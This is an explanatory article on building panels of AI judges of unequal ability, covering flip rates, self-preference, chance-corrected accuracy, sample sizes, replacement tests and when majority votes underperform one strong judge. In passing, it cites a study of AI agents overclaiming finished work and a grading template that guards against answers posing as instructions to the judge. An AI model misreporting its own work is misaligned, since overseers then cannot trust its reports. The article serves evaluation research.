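# Combining verdicts from AI judges of unequal ability

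## What a panel of AI judges does

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another model, or sometimes its own. A panel is a group of judges that grade the same item, together with a rule that combines their verdicts into one. Developers use judges to rank models, select training data and decide between versions of a system. They use panels for the same jobs when they do not want to depend on a single judge.

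AI judges came into use because the older ways of grading open-ended text are slow or crude. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes expert human graders as still the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. Programs that match strings of text are cheap but fail on harmless differences, such as a date written in British order when the answer key uses American order. In the paper's essay and biology tasks, a model given one clear rubric (a written statement of what earns which mark) did as well as a small pilot group of non-expert human graders, and sometimes better, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

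### How a model judges an output

An AI judge is usually an ordinary chat model prompted to act as a judge. *Model Grading*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, Inspect, shows a typical setup. The software fills a template with the question, the submitted answer, a criterion and instructions. The criterion can be as specific as "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France." The instructions ask the judge to reason step by step and finish with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. A small program then takes the last grade in the judge's response as the verdict. If it finds no grade, the answer goes unscored. The template also marks off each field with a new random code, which makes it harder for text in a submitted answer to pass as instructions to the judge.

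With other prompts, the judge gives a score. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning before the number. In a third kind of prompt, the judge compares two responses and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. People often find comparing easier than giving an absolute score, but a comparison needs two outputs, and their order can affect the verdict. When Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the two responses in *Who Judges Matters*, judges from four families of 2024 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Careful testers therefore have every pair judged in both orders.

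Any of these prompts can include a reference answer. This usually helps, because the judge can compare the output with the reference instead of having to know the answer itself. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open models scored outputs one at a time from 1 to 5. The higher-scoring output matched the human choice 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% with one.

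### Correct answers and matters of taste

To measure how good a judge is, a tester compares its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts the tester treats as correct. A reference label may come from an expert, a majority of several people, or a mechanical check such as running a program's tests. A judge's competence is how well its verdicts match the reference labels on a stated kind of item.

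A question about capital cities has one right label, but many grading tasks allow more than one reasonable rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call such tasks indeterminate in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. For example, two people can differ over whether a long reply is helpful, and the toxicity of a remark can depend on the culture around it.

The usual procedure collects several human ratings and keeps the most frequent. Suppose ten people rate a comment and six call it toxic. The reference label is then "toxic", and the other four opinions disappear. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) keeps them, and takes as its target the share of people who chose each category:

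$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_j = i]$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $y_j$ is the label that person $j$ gave, and the bracketed term equals 1 when that label is $i$ and 0 otherwise. The comment gets 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic". A judge that answers "toxic" on every run matches the majority label perfectly but overstates the share of "toxic" labels by 40 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases its statistics on a single human truth, but even it acknowledges that the target may have to be a distribution where people systematically disagree.

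The choice of target affects which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for indeterminacy. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) studied ratings of code summaries and of programmers' notes on their code changes. It found that pooling ratings into a single label often made AI judges appear to match or surpass human raters who disagreed among themselves.

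Some disagreement is just error, though. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked researchers to rate proposals for AI safety research and then discuss their differences in pairs. Some differences were substantive, while others arose because one person had misread the proposal. Estimated agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards, though the second figure counts only ratings that researchers held with strong confidence. It therefore seems wise to check how much of a spread remains after discussion before making it the target. Voting suits items that have a correct answer. It returns one verdict per item, so it discards the spread even when the judges' disagreements resemble people's.

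### Why people pool judges

*Grader*, the manual page for a panel tool in Microsoft's agent-testing software, recommends a panel when one judge is "too noisy or biased". Pooling verdicts does not reduce noise and bias equally well.

Noise is random error that makes the same judge give different verdicts on the same input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of the prompts. The average flip rate was 6.4% over the whole set and 32.2% on the ten prompts where its verdicts varied, though the overall winner never changed. At temperature 1, where sampling is more random, the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had a mean flip rate near 14% across 29 tasks.

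A strong recent judge can be much more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished, and sampled its verdict eight times on each of 774 runs. A single verdict matched the majority verdict 97.7% of the time. Noise alone is a weak reason to add other models, because the best judges may have little of it and asking the same judge several times averages it out.

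Asking the same AI judge again repeats its bias, but a different model might not share that bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. One of the smallest, Qwen 3 8B, was almost perfectly consistent between runs, with a reliability of 0.992. It also favoured one position. When pairs were shown in both orders, it chose that position about 69% of the time, while a judge without this bias would choose it half the time.

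Much of the worry about AI judges concerns favouritism. In the medical tests of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The effect was about as large when the judges could not see who had written each answer.

Awuni and colleagues looked for the same tendency between models of the same family, with no judge grading its own text. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge, because a Qwen judge's preference for Qwen answers over others mostly reflects the quality of those answers. Gemma answers received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% on average from the other three judges. The gap was positive in all four families, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity seems to account for much of it. Each word piece was about twice as predictable to a judge in text from its own family, and controlling for predictability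 reduced the statistical effect by 61%.

However, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. The ten models in the study assessed sets of story constraints picked from a shared list, so there was no prose style to recognise. This is consistent with the evidence of self-preference if judges mainly favour text that resembles what they would have written. Favouritism would then matter more when judges grade essays than when they grade short answers in a fixed form.

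Using judges from different model families dilutes this kind of preference. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, goes further and excludes any judge from the same vendor as the model under test. Neither measure helps with mistakes that all the judges share, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found to be common.

The remaining reason to use a panel is to save money. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularised panels partly by showing that three small models cost a seventh to an eighth as much as one GPT-4 judge. Prices still differ widely. In April 2026, according to list prices given by Norman and colleagues, a million input tokens cost $5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 20 cents with Qwen 3 8B. However, a panel that includes the expensive judge costs more than that judge alone, because each added member requires another call on every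 item. The added members therefore have to improve accuracy enough to justify the extra cost.

### Why the judges in one panel differ in ability

Panels often deliberately combine judges of unequal ability. Microsoft suggests pairing one strong judge with one or two cheaper ones, and the sample panel in UK AISI's documentation includes Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and Llama 3 70B, from 2024. Norman and colleagues' results give an idea of how much such judges can differ in ability. JudgeBench contains 350 items with objectively correct labels, and MT-Bench contains 2,391 comparisons labeled with human experts' preferences. The models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off.

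| Judge | Released | Right on JudgeBench | Right on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 66.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 64.5% | 81.0% |

Model size and generation both affect scores on JudgeBench, where GPT-5.4 scores more than eleven points above its small version and nearly fifteen above the older GPT-4o. These differences almost vanish on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, after correcting the scores for chance agreement. A panel whose members seem equally good at judging preferences may therefore include one expert at judging facts and several members that do little better than guess.

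Larger judges are not always more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested Qwen3 judges of several sizes on four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to 67.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model. On the broader PandaLM set, the smaller of these two models scored 77.9% and the larger 76.9%. No judge came first on all four datasets.

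A model near the frontier can be the weak judge. When Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between AI safety proposals, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experienced researchers' labels 60% of the time, and Opus 5 was near chance. Other researchers agreed with those labels an estimated 77% of the time. The test had only 92 pairs, so each figure is uncertain by about ten points, but a judge's general reputation is still poor evidence of its competence on a particular task.

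### One strong judge and several weak ones

Suppose a panel grades answers as correct or incorrect, and half of the answers are correct. One strong judge is right 90% of the time, on both correct and incorrect answers. Several weak judges are each right 60% of the time. Over 1,000 answers, the strong judge makes about 100 mistakes and each weak judge about 400, compared with about 500 from tossing a coin. Yang and colleagues measured similar accuracies on LLMBar, with 90.0% for GLM-5.1 and 61.7% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

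The builder can get one verdict from this group in four main ways. One is to follow the best judge and ignore the others. A majority vote counts every judge equally and returns the verdict that most of them gave. A weighted vote gives judges different weights, usually according to competence, so the strong judge counts more than any weak one. The most elaborate methods also estimate which judges tend to be wrong on the same items, and give less weight to votes that merely repeat each other.

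Common software tends to give judges equal weight. UK AISI's tool requires more than half of the panel to agree on a grade, and Microsoft's offers the mean, the median, the lowest score or a majority, all unweighted. The choice between unweighted rules can still affect the scores. *DLawBench* takes the median of its three judges' scores, and in two of its grading categories, using the mean instead would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

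Whether a vote improves on the strong judge depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes, as well as on their individual accuracy. The standard mathematics assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the correct label is fixed, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's. If each weak judge passes an incorrect answer with probability 0.4, then under this assumption two particular weak judges both pass it with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the same misleading wording fools both, they pass it together up to 40% of the time, and the second vote adds little or nothing. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that a weighted vote with accurate weights is the best possible rule under conditional independence, but that AI judges will often violate the assumption because they share training text, designs and prompts.

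The builder of a panel therefore needs to measure how competent each judge is and how often the judges fail together. The builder can then decide whether to run the whole panel or only its best member, which weak judges to drop, how much weight to give the rest, and how many labelled answers to set aside for checking the result.

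## Measuring how far a judge is above chance

An accuracy of 60% is strong for a judge that chooses between five equally common grades but weak for one that chooses between two. If 60% of the outputs deserve the same verdict, a judge can score 60% by always giving that verdict. The builder of a panel therefore has to compare each judge's accuracy with the chance level, which is the score a judge would get if its verdicts carried no information about the outputs. The builder then has to work out how much of the difference could be luck.

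### The items and the chance level

The test should use the kind of item that the panel will grade, with the same prompt and settings, because a judge that is competent in one setup is often less so in another. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that ran a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and took its preferences as correct without testing them. Another study in the same review found that AI judges agreed with people less in Bengali and Odia. Accuracy can also change with the settings. When Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between AI safety proposals, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort.

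For a task with $K$ possible labels, the chance level is

$$c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k r_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of items with reference label $k$, and $r_k$ is the share of the judge's verdicts that are $k$. If the reference labels are equally common, chance agreement is $1/K$ however the judge's verdicts are distributed, which is one half for two options and one fifth for five grades.

When some labels are more common than others, the chance level depends on how often the judge gives each verdict. Suppose response A is better in 40% of pairs, response B is better in another 40%, and the rest are ties. A judge that guesses evenly among the three verdicts is right a third of the time. A judge that only guesses between A and B is right 40% of the time, and one that always declares a tie is right 20% of the time. The strictest comparison is with a judge that always gives the most common label,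 since anyone can match that score without looking at an item.

In pairwise tests, the order of the responses can also distort the score. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32.0% of its verdicts on LLMBar when they reversed the two responses. Judges from the MiniMax family, which were more accurate, still changed 11.7% to 14.7%. If the tester shows every pair in both orders, a judge that always picks the first response scores exactly 50%, because each position holds the better response half the time. The two verdicts count as one item, worth a full mark if both are right and half a mark if only one is.

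### Accuracy and its uncertainty

The reference labels are usually the expensive part. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 healthcare studies validated their judges without any human expert, and that the median study used three experts. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shortage of experts in COBOL and other old programming languages, and warn of a loop in which organisations rely on untested judges to assess other models' outputs. Labellers should not see the judge's verdicts before they finish labelling, because some of the agreement would then come from the judge's influence on them.

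Suppose a judge matches 120 of 200 labels on a task with two equally common options. Its measured accuracy, $\hat p$, is 60%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its true accuracy, and unlike the simplest textbook formula it behaves well with small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 53% to 67%. To test the score against chance, the tester divides the distance from the chance level by the standard error that an uninformed judge would have:

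$$\frac{\hat p - c}{\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.25/200}} \approx 2.8$$

A judge that guessed at random would score at least this far from 50%, in either direction, in about one of every 200 tests. This judge's verdicts very probably contain some information about the items, though perhaps not much.

The same arithmetic, run in advance, shows how many labels to collect. To detect a true accuracy $p_1$ when the chance level is $p_0$, the tester needs about

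$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

labels. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a judge of that accuracy four times out of five.

| True accuracy (chance is 50%) | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Halving a judge's distance from chance roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to show that it is above chance. The judges whose usefulness is most in doubt therefore take the most labels to test. Fifty labels are enough to show that a judge with 70% accuracy is better than chance, but usually not enough for a judge with 60% accuracy.

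### When most outputs are good

Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's ability when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are good. A judge that passes all of them is right 90% of the time, even though it can't tell good outputs from bad ones. A second judge, which passes 720 of the 900 good outputs and fails 80 of the 100 bad ones, can tell them apart but is right only 80% of the time.

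Two rates separate these judges. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that a judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails:

$$\text{Se} = \frac{\text{good outputs passed}}{\text{all good outputs}}, \qquad \text{Sp} = \frac{\text{bad outputs failed}}{\text{all bad outputs}}$$

Balanced accuracy is their average, and Youden's J rescales it so that an uninformative judge gets 0 and a perfect judge 1:

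$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{Se} + \text{Sp}}{2}, \qquad J = \text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1$$

The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its J is 0. The other judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, so its J is 0.6. J is negative when a judge passes a larger share of the bad outputs than of the good ones.

Cohen's kappa also removes agreement due to chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement between judge and labels, and $c$ is the chance level defined above, then

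$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - c}{1 - c}$$

The judge that passes everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but its chance level is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. The second judge agrees with the labels 80% of the time and passes 74% of all outputs. Its chance level is 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26, or 0.692, so its kappa is (0.8 − 0.692)/(1 − 0.692), or about 0.35.

That figure looks much worse than a J of 0.6, and the reason is the mix of outputs. With a share $\pi$ of good outputs, the top of the kappa fraction equals $2\pi(1-\pi)J$, which shrinks as one label becomes rare. A judge with unchanged skill can therefore have very different kappas:

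| Judge | Good outputs | Accuracy | J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 90% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 99% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Kappa misleads when a tester compares judges across datasets with different mixes, or applies a fixed standard such as "above 0.6 is good". It remains useful for comparing judges on the same items, for tasks with several labels, and for measuring agreement between two people when neither counts as correct. One limitation of J is that it gives equal weight to wrongly passing a bad output and wrongly failing a good one.

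A judge can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the faulty ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether AI judges could find faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs. The AI judges agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a judge that approved every pair would have done about as well. The AI judges found 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%. J, calculated from the paper's precision and recall, is about 0.35 for one person and about 0.1 for a panel of three AI verdicts.

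*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a stricter measure of the same form. Its AI reviewers had to notice when an answer relied on a clause no longer in force. Their score was the share of these faults they caught, minus the share of matching correct answers they wrongly flagged. To avoid giving credit for lucky objections, the paper counted a catch only if the reviewer named the replaced clause and gave the right reason.

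Rare faults also make J hard to estimate. A random sample of 200 outputs, 90% of them good, contains about 20 bad ones. If the judge rejects 16 of these, its measured specificity is 80%, but the Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%. Labelling 100 good and 100 bad outputs instead narrows the 95% margin on J from about 0.18 to 0.11. The tester can choose this mix because sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one kind of output. Accuracy on the balanced sample is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use, though. The bad outputs should also be typical ones, because obvious faults would inflate the judge's measured specificity.

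### What 92 pairs can show

TASTE, a test by Baig and colleagues that uses 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, shows that a small sample can establish little about how far a judge is above chance. The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, with Fable 5 scoring highest, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Each model judged every pair in both orders, with and without the question the proposals were meant to answer. Baig and colleagues averaged the resulting probabilities into one verdict per pair, so repeated runs did not inflate the sample. If they had counted the four versions as 368 separate items, the standard error would have fallen from 5.2 points to 2.6, and 60% would have looked clearly above chance. Repeating a question reduces the noise in one judge's answer, but it adds no new proposals or labels.

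A score of 60% corresponds to about 55 correct pairs, with a Wilson interval from 50% to 69%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance, and the result supports no stronger claim. Random guessing would get 55 or more pairs right about 4% of the time. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would reach that score in roughly half of all such tests. Real models share many errors, which lowers that figure, but the best score among many models should still be discounted somewhat. The design also had limited power, since a judge with a true accuracy of 60% would score significantly above chance only about half the time.

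Even those calculations assume that the pairs are independent. The 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, and four of these appear in ten pairs each, so a judge that misreads one of them can get ten pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs without those four, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. One researcher also supplied around 40% of the labels, so high scores on TASTE partly reflect agreement with that person.

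The human figure is an estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller. This gave 77% agreement on 85 pairs, excluding ties. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% when they varied which pairs to drop from the most common proposals. On the 50 pairs where they could compare the labeller directly with one other researcher, agreement was 83%.

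Small changes to the prompt change how the models rank. When asked to predict a particular researcher's preference, as in the main test, Opus 5 scored 51%, but it scored 62% when it gave its own opinion. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66% when its prompt included the researchers' earlier ratings, although the written justifications suggest that models used such examples to pick up crude rules about each person's favourite techniques. With margins of about ten points, these results cannot show which model is the best judge of proposals.

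Separately, a reader's comment on the LessWrong forum post of *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* suggests that more time might improve both the researchers' labels and the models' verdicts. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web.

The low scores are no more conclusive than the high ones. On the headline test, Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6-sol 48%, although Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general agentic benchmarks, which test how well a model carries out tasks on its own. The lowest score, 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not significantly below chance. To be so at the usual 5% level, a model would have to get 36 or fewer of the 92 pairs right, or about 39%.

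### Judges that score below chance

A score below 50% is often just bad luck. For example, the smallest Qwen3 judge scored 46.3% on LLMBar, but its interval runs from 41.6% to 51.1%.

A judge can also score low because it favors one position. If the better response comes second in 60% of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first response will be right 40% of the time. Its score rises to exactly 50% when the tester shows each pair in both orders, so swapping the order helps diagnose this bias as well as guard against it.

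A judge that scores well below chance over many items probably prefers the wrong feature. A test can easily cause this if the worse answers look more attractive. For instance, a judge that rewards length will do badly if the worse answer is usually longer. When Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers, they measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 in the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 in the MiniMax judges.

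In 18 of TASTE's pairs, both proposals answer the same question. With that question in the prompt, Fable 5 was right on 31% of these pairs, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answer different questions. Sixteen of the 19 models scored below 40% on the 18 pairs. Researchers and models were both told to judge the ideas themselves and give little thought to how well they answered the question. The models seem to have done the opposite. For the 18 pairs, 42% of their justifications rested mainly on fit to the question, compared with 5% for the others.

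Eighteen pairs are very few, and 16 models failing on the same pairs are not 16 independent pieces of evidence. In a more direct check, Baig and colleagues also removed the question from the prompt. The average accuracy of five leading models rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs and did not change on the other 74, which makes a misplaced preference more likely than bad luck. Fable 5 reached only 47% without the question, though, so the check does not show that the models had a good criterion to use once they dropped the bad one.

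In principle, a judge that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right, because the builder can reverse its verdicts. Reversal would raise Fable 5's accuracy from 31% to 69% on the 18 pairs but lower it on the other 74. A builder should consider reversing a judge only if the low score recurs on fresh items of the same kind, and correcting the prompt is usually safer.

### Noisy labels and human ceilings

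Reference labels contain mistakes too. Suppose a two-way label is right with probability $r$, the judge is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy $m$ is

$$m = ar + (1-a)(1-r), \qquad \text{or} \qquad m - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2r-1)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 90% of the labels are right, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. This noise moves scores towards chance but never past it, as long as more than half the labels are right. It can make a good judge look mediocre, but it doesn't explain why a judge would be consistently below chance.

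To roughly estimate the effect on TASTE, suppose the researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors. Their 77% agreement would then mean each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would score about 87%, and a judge that scored 60% would really be right about 64% of the time. This assumes that one proposal in each pair is actually better. If the researchers simply want different things, there is no correct label for the formula to recover.

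The weakest assumption is that the labellers' mistakes are independent of the judge's. If both tend to prefer longer answers, they will make some of the same mistakes, and the judge's measured accuracy will be too high. More labels from the same people will not reveal this, so the tester needs a different source for at least some of the labels, such as experts with more time or a mechanical check.

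Because people disagree, testers often report a human ceiling, which is the score a person gets against other people's labels. Yang and colleagues compared each human annotator's labels with those of the other annotators, then compared the AI judges on the same basis. On PandaLM, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753 and the people reached 0.920, so the judge had plenty of room to improve. On another dataset, Judge's Verdict, the best AI judge scored higher than the people, at 0.620 compared with 0.562.

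As the second result shows, a judge can score above the ceiling. A majority of several people is steadier than any one of them, and a consistent judge can match that majority more often than a typical person does. The ceiling is useful for interpreting a judge's score. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* puts agreement between human raters at about 0.7 on a normalised scale, so a judge scoring 0.65 in healthcare would be close to human level. The same score would be poor on a task where people almost always agree.

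### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a formal test of whether an AI judge is good enough to use in place of a person. The test needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items. The tester sets one annotator aside, then measures how well that person and the AI judge each agree with the remaining annotators. The judge wins the comparison if it does at least as well as the person, within a margin that allows for its lower cost. The tester repeats this for each annotator, and the judge passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

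The test also yields a number for ranking judges, which is the average probability that the judge's label is as good as, or better than, that of a randomly chosen annotator. Calderon and colleagues tried six models with several prompts on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. This count is lenient because a dataset is included if any one of the many combinations of model and prompt passes.

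The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out much crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement in a follow-up whose authors include all three of the original ones. Their method needs at least three labels per item but does not need to know who gave them. It works by resampling:

1. Draw a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
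2. Measure the agreement among the human labels, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with more than two annotators.
3. Replace one human label per item with the AI judge's label, and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat many times. The judge passes if agreement stays above the human level, minus a small margin, in at least 95% of the repetitions.

With three labels per item, the default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so agreement has to stay above 0.56 after the substitution. If human agreement is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because people then share too little opinion for a judge to preserve.

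They applied it to 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, or 35%. Using the best of five prompting methods for each judge raised this to 95, or 47%, though some of the increase is probably luck from having five tries. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one dataset is weak grounds for trusting that judge on another.

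*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) points out that the original test measures alignment with the human group, not correctness. The same is true of the test's successor. A judge can therefore pass while sharing the annotators' mistakes, or fail because it has better information than they do and its correct labels lower the agreement.

A judge can contribute to a panel's vote without being good enough to replace a human annotator. On a two-way task where the annotators are right 90% of the time, a judge that is right 65% of the time will usually fail a replacement test, but its verdicts still carry information. To decide whether to include it, a builder needs its sensitivity and specificity on the relevant items, with intervals, more than a pass or a fail.

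## Equal votes and when weak judges outvote a strong one

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote among many mediocre judges can reach the right verdict almost every time under certain conditions. Two of the conditions are that the judges are equally able and make their mistakes independently, and panels of AI judges often meet neither.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

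Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, set out the assumptions. The judges choose between two options, one of which is correct, and neither is more likely in advance. Every judge is right with the same probability $p$, and their choices are independent. If the number of judges $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{h=m}^{n} \binom{n}{h} p^h (1-p)^{n-h}, \qquad m = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

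Here $h$ is the number of judges who are right, and $m$ is the smallest number that makes a majority. As $n$ grows, $P_n$ rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half.

To see why, add two judges to the panel. They can change its verdict only if the existing vote was decided by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. Sometimes they rescue a panel that was about to be wrong, and sometimes they spoil a correct verdict. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in accuracy:

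$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m\,(2p-1)$$

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the change has the same sign as $2p-1$. The judges therefore correct more verdicts than they make wrong if they are usually right, and fewer if they are usually wrong.

| Each judge is right | 3 judges | 7 judges | 15 judges | 41 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 21.3% | 9.7% |
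| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 90.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 96.7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Numbers are a slow substitute for ability. It takes 41 independent judges at 60% to do about as well as three at 80%.

Judges can also have good average accuracy and still fail the theorem's main condition. Suppose each judge passes 95% of good outputs but fails only 45% of bad ones. Its balanced accuracy is 70%, well above the 50% expected by chance. A majority vote of seven such judges, if they were independent, would be more lenient than each judge alone. It would pass almost every good output but fail only 39% of bad ones, so its balanced accuracy would be slightly below 70%. A majority vote improves accuracy on both kinds of output only if the judges are right more than half the time on each.

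### One strong judge among weaker ones

Take three independent judges who are right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly one is wrong:

- all three right: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.420
- only the 70% judge wrong: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.180
- only the 75% judge wrong: 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.140
- only the 80% judge wrong: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.105

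These add up to 0.845. The panel is right 84.5% of the time, 4.5 points more than its best member.

With one judge at 90% accuracy and two at 60%, all three are right with probability 0.324, one of the weak judges alone is wrong with probability 0.432, and the strong judge alone is wrong with probability 0.036. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.792, almost eleven points below the strong judge's own accuracy, even though both added judges are better than chance.

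The loss comes entirely from items where the two weak judges agree with each other but not with the strong one. In 1,000 items, they correctly overrule it on 36 (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) and wrongly overrule it on 144 (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4). The panel therefore makes 208 mistakes, compared with 100 for the strong judge alone.

Adding more weak judges helps much less than one might expect. With six at 60%, the panel has seven members and needs four correct votes. If the strong judge is right, at least three of the six must agree with it, which happens with probability 0.821. If it is wrong, at least four must be right, which happens with probability 0.544. The majority's accuracy is therefore

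$$0.9 \times 0.821 + 0.1 \times 0.544 \approx 0.793$$

With four weak judges, the majority is right 78.6% of the time, slightly less often than with two. The panel needs 32 weak judges before its majority is right more often than the strong judge alone, and even then the difference is less than 0.1 percentage points. The builder would be paying for 33 verdicts on each item to get about the same accuracy as the strong judge alone.

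For a panel of three, there is an exact test of whether voting beats the best member. Call the best judge's accuracy $p_1$ and the others' $p_2$ and $p_3$. The majority does better when correct overrulings outnumber wrong ones, so that $(1-p_1)p_2p_3 > p_1(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$. Rearranged, this becomes a comparison of odds:

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} \times \frac{p_3}{1-p_3} > \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

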